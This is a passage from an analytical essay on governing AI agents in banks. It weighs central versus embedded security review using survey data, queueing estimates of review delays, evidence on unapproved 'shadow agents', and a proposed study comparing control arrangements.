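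Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part. The gap it identifies is in controls on data risk, which are only some of the controls on AI. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to present their controls favourably.

In the survey, 84% of firms also had "centralised governance or model-risk forums", while business leaders and executives typically held responsibility for AI systems. But a forum may be a committee that meets once a month, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how many firms enforce central rules on each tool call.

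Most of these firms haven't yet given agents much authority. Of those that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. An arrangement that has worked for agents that only recommend actions may not work for the invoice agent.

Builders may also know less about their agents than Arthur assumes. Among the surveyed firms, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they developed themselves, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers. The bank's developers might understand their harness well and still have to trust the supplier's account of the model inside it.

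The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA praised one firm for having an independent ethics panel review proposed AI uses before deployment. It criticised others for adding governance only after deployment, or for not adapting their monitoring as systems changed. A UK firm that chose builder ownership would therefore still be wise to have someone independent check its riskiest agents before release.

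### The cost of a central queue

Central review can delay releases. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three private discussions with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) concludes that caution among second-line risk staff "may delay AI deployment pipelines". Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Possible reasons for the delay include a shortage of people who understood AI and the wish to prove to supervisors that the firm had met every expectation. The summary gives no figures for how long agents were delayed.

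Queueing theory shows how a shortage of reviewers can turn into a long delay. Suppose a security office has five engineers who can each finish two reviews a week, and builders send it eight requests a week. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, a request waits about 1.4 working days on average before an engineer starts on it. If requests rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a week, the average wait grows about sixfold, to almost nine working days.

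Moving the engineers into product teams could make the delay worse. Suppose each of five teams has one engineer and produces 1.6 requests a week, so that the total is still eight. An engineer with nothing to do can no longer help one with a backlog. For a single reviewer, the average time from request to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of reviews the engineer can finish in a week and λ is the number of requests. That gives 1 / (2 − 1.6), or 2.5 weeks, compared with just under four working days when the five engineers share a queue. To match the shared queue, an embedded engineer would have to finish almost three reviews a week. This is possible, because someone who helped design the agent has less to learn about it. But a firm shouldn't assume that embedding saves time without measuring it.

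Firms can also send fewer requests to reviewers. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decision tree that Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses to sort AI projects. The bank sorts them by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Together, these factors determine each project's risk level and controls. If low-risk projects could go ahead with standard controls, reviewers would have more time for agents that move money.

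Several participants in the Bank of England's discussions suggested changing the review itself. Traditional validation examines how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is often impossible to establish for a large language model. These participants preferred to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around what a system does. Sending a false account number straight to the gateway is one such test, because it doesn't require anyone to explain the model's reasoning.

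### Does strict control produce shadow agents?

A shadow agent is one that people in the firm use without the security office's knowledge. Clinton says most use of shadow agents starts because the approved route is slow. He offers no data, and his company sells agents, so it benefits when firms approve them quickly.

The best support for his claim is *Reimagine 2026*, an AWS report that Markovic summarises. Over nine months, AWS held confidential interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. AWS reports that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. The report doesn't establish how many do. AWS also sells agent software, and it interviewed executives, who may not know what their teams do without permission.

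Surveys provide figures, but their questions are less direct. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes one that FT Longitude conducted with SAS and Microsoft. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) presents another. In its 2025 survey, EY asked about agents that employees create themselves.

| Survey | Who answered | Commercial interest | What it counted | Result |
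|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Longitude, via IT-Online, October 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | SAS and Microsoft sell AI software | Banks with at least one language model "outside formal governance frameworks" | 92% |
| EY, March 2026 | Technology executives | EY sells advice on AI | Department-level AI initiatives "operating without formal approval or oversight" | 52% |
| EY, 2025 | Top executives | EY sells advice on AI | Firms with formal, firm-wide policies, among those that let employees build or deploy agents | 60% |

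The 92% includes banks with a single forgotten experiment as well as banks with dozens of unapproved models. It also doesn't show that strict control caused these models, because only 18% of the banks had fully operational governance processes. At least 10% of the banks must have had both such processes and an unapproved model, since 92% and 18% add up to 110%. The processes evidently don't remove every unapproved model, but the survey can't show whether they lead to more of them.

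EY's 2026 figures fit loose control at least as well as strict control. In the same survey, 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, so departments in their firms may have skipped approval because nobody insisted on it. The 2025 survey also suggests loose control. Two-thirds of firms let employees build or deploy agents in some form, and 40% of those firms, or about 27% of all firms surveyed, had no formal policies for it. An employee at one of these firms could, without breaking any rule, create an agent that the security office didn't know about.

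So the evidence supports the narrower claim that slow approval leads some teams to avoid the approval process. A strict rule can still be quick to apply. The gateway can refuse a 12,000-euro payment almost immediately, while a lenient committee might take a month to approve a harmless agent. An outright ban might also drive people to hide their agents, but these surveys didn't test that.

The harm from shadow agents also depends more on what they can reach than on how many there are, so strict limits on access can reduce it even if slow approval leads employees to create more of them. For example, if the payment system accepts requests only through the gateway, an unapproved agent can't pay anyone. It could still leak supplier prices if a clerk pasted them into an outside service.

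Anthropic responded by giving employees an approved place to build agents. Clinton reports that non-engineers in the company's governance, risk and compliance teams used Claude Code to build their own agents on an internal platform, where security staff could see them. The agents answer security questionnaires and flag changes in suppliers' terms, among other tasks. A bank's shared sandbox could serve the same purpose if it were the easiest place to build an agent.

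### What a fair comparison would measure

None of the findings above compares incident rates or delivery times between firms with different arrangements. The surveys count policies and unapproved projects, while JPMorganChase and Arthur describe how they think firms should work.

Security chiefs can also learn from one another. Earlier in 2026, more than 30 CISOs met weekly through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group, to discuss how to adopt agents safely. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reports that the resulting toolkit, published in July, covers governance models, security controls, monitoring and operational risks. It may help a firm that is starting from nothing. But CISOs see the damage from an incident more directly than the damage from a late release, so a firm can't rely on their guidance alone to decide how much control is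 worth the delay.

A study that compared the arrangements would need to measure several outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious incidents and money lost per agent per year | Firms with better monitoring find more incidents |
| Delay | Days from first proposal to release | Leaving out projects that teams abandoned while waiting |
| Blocked work | Legitimate tool calls refused, and hours spent on exceptions | Teams that stop asking generate no refusals |
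| Shadow agents | Agents in network or spending records but not in the registry | Strict firms may search harder |
| Staff cost | Hours in security, product teams and audit | Embedded engineers' time may fall under a product team's budget |

Comparing firms could be misleading, since a firm might centralise control because its agents are dangerous. A large bank could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar teams to different control arrangements, or by moving teams between them at different times. The agents would need to be in the same risk tier, and the same people would have to look for incidents in every group.

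Serious incidents may be too rare for a single bank to study. If 2% of agents caused one each year under one arrangement and 1% under another, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if agents from the same team tended to share mistakes. Even Lloyds, with hundreds of agent projects, would have too few.

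Researchers could get an earlier answer by sending every team's controls the same set of bad requests, taken from the security office's pre-release tests. They could then compare how many each arrangement blocked, how many legitimate payments it refused, and how long each team took to fix a faulty rule.
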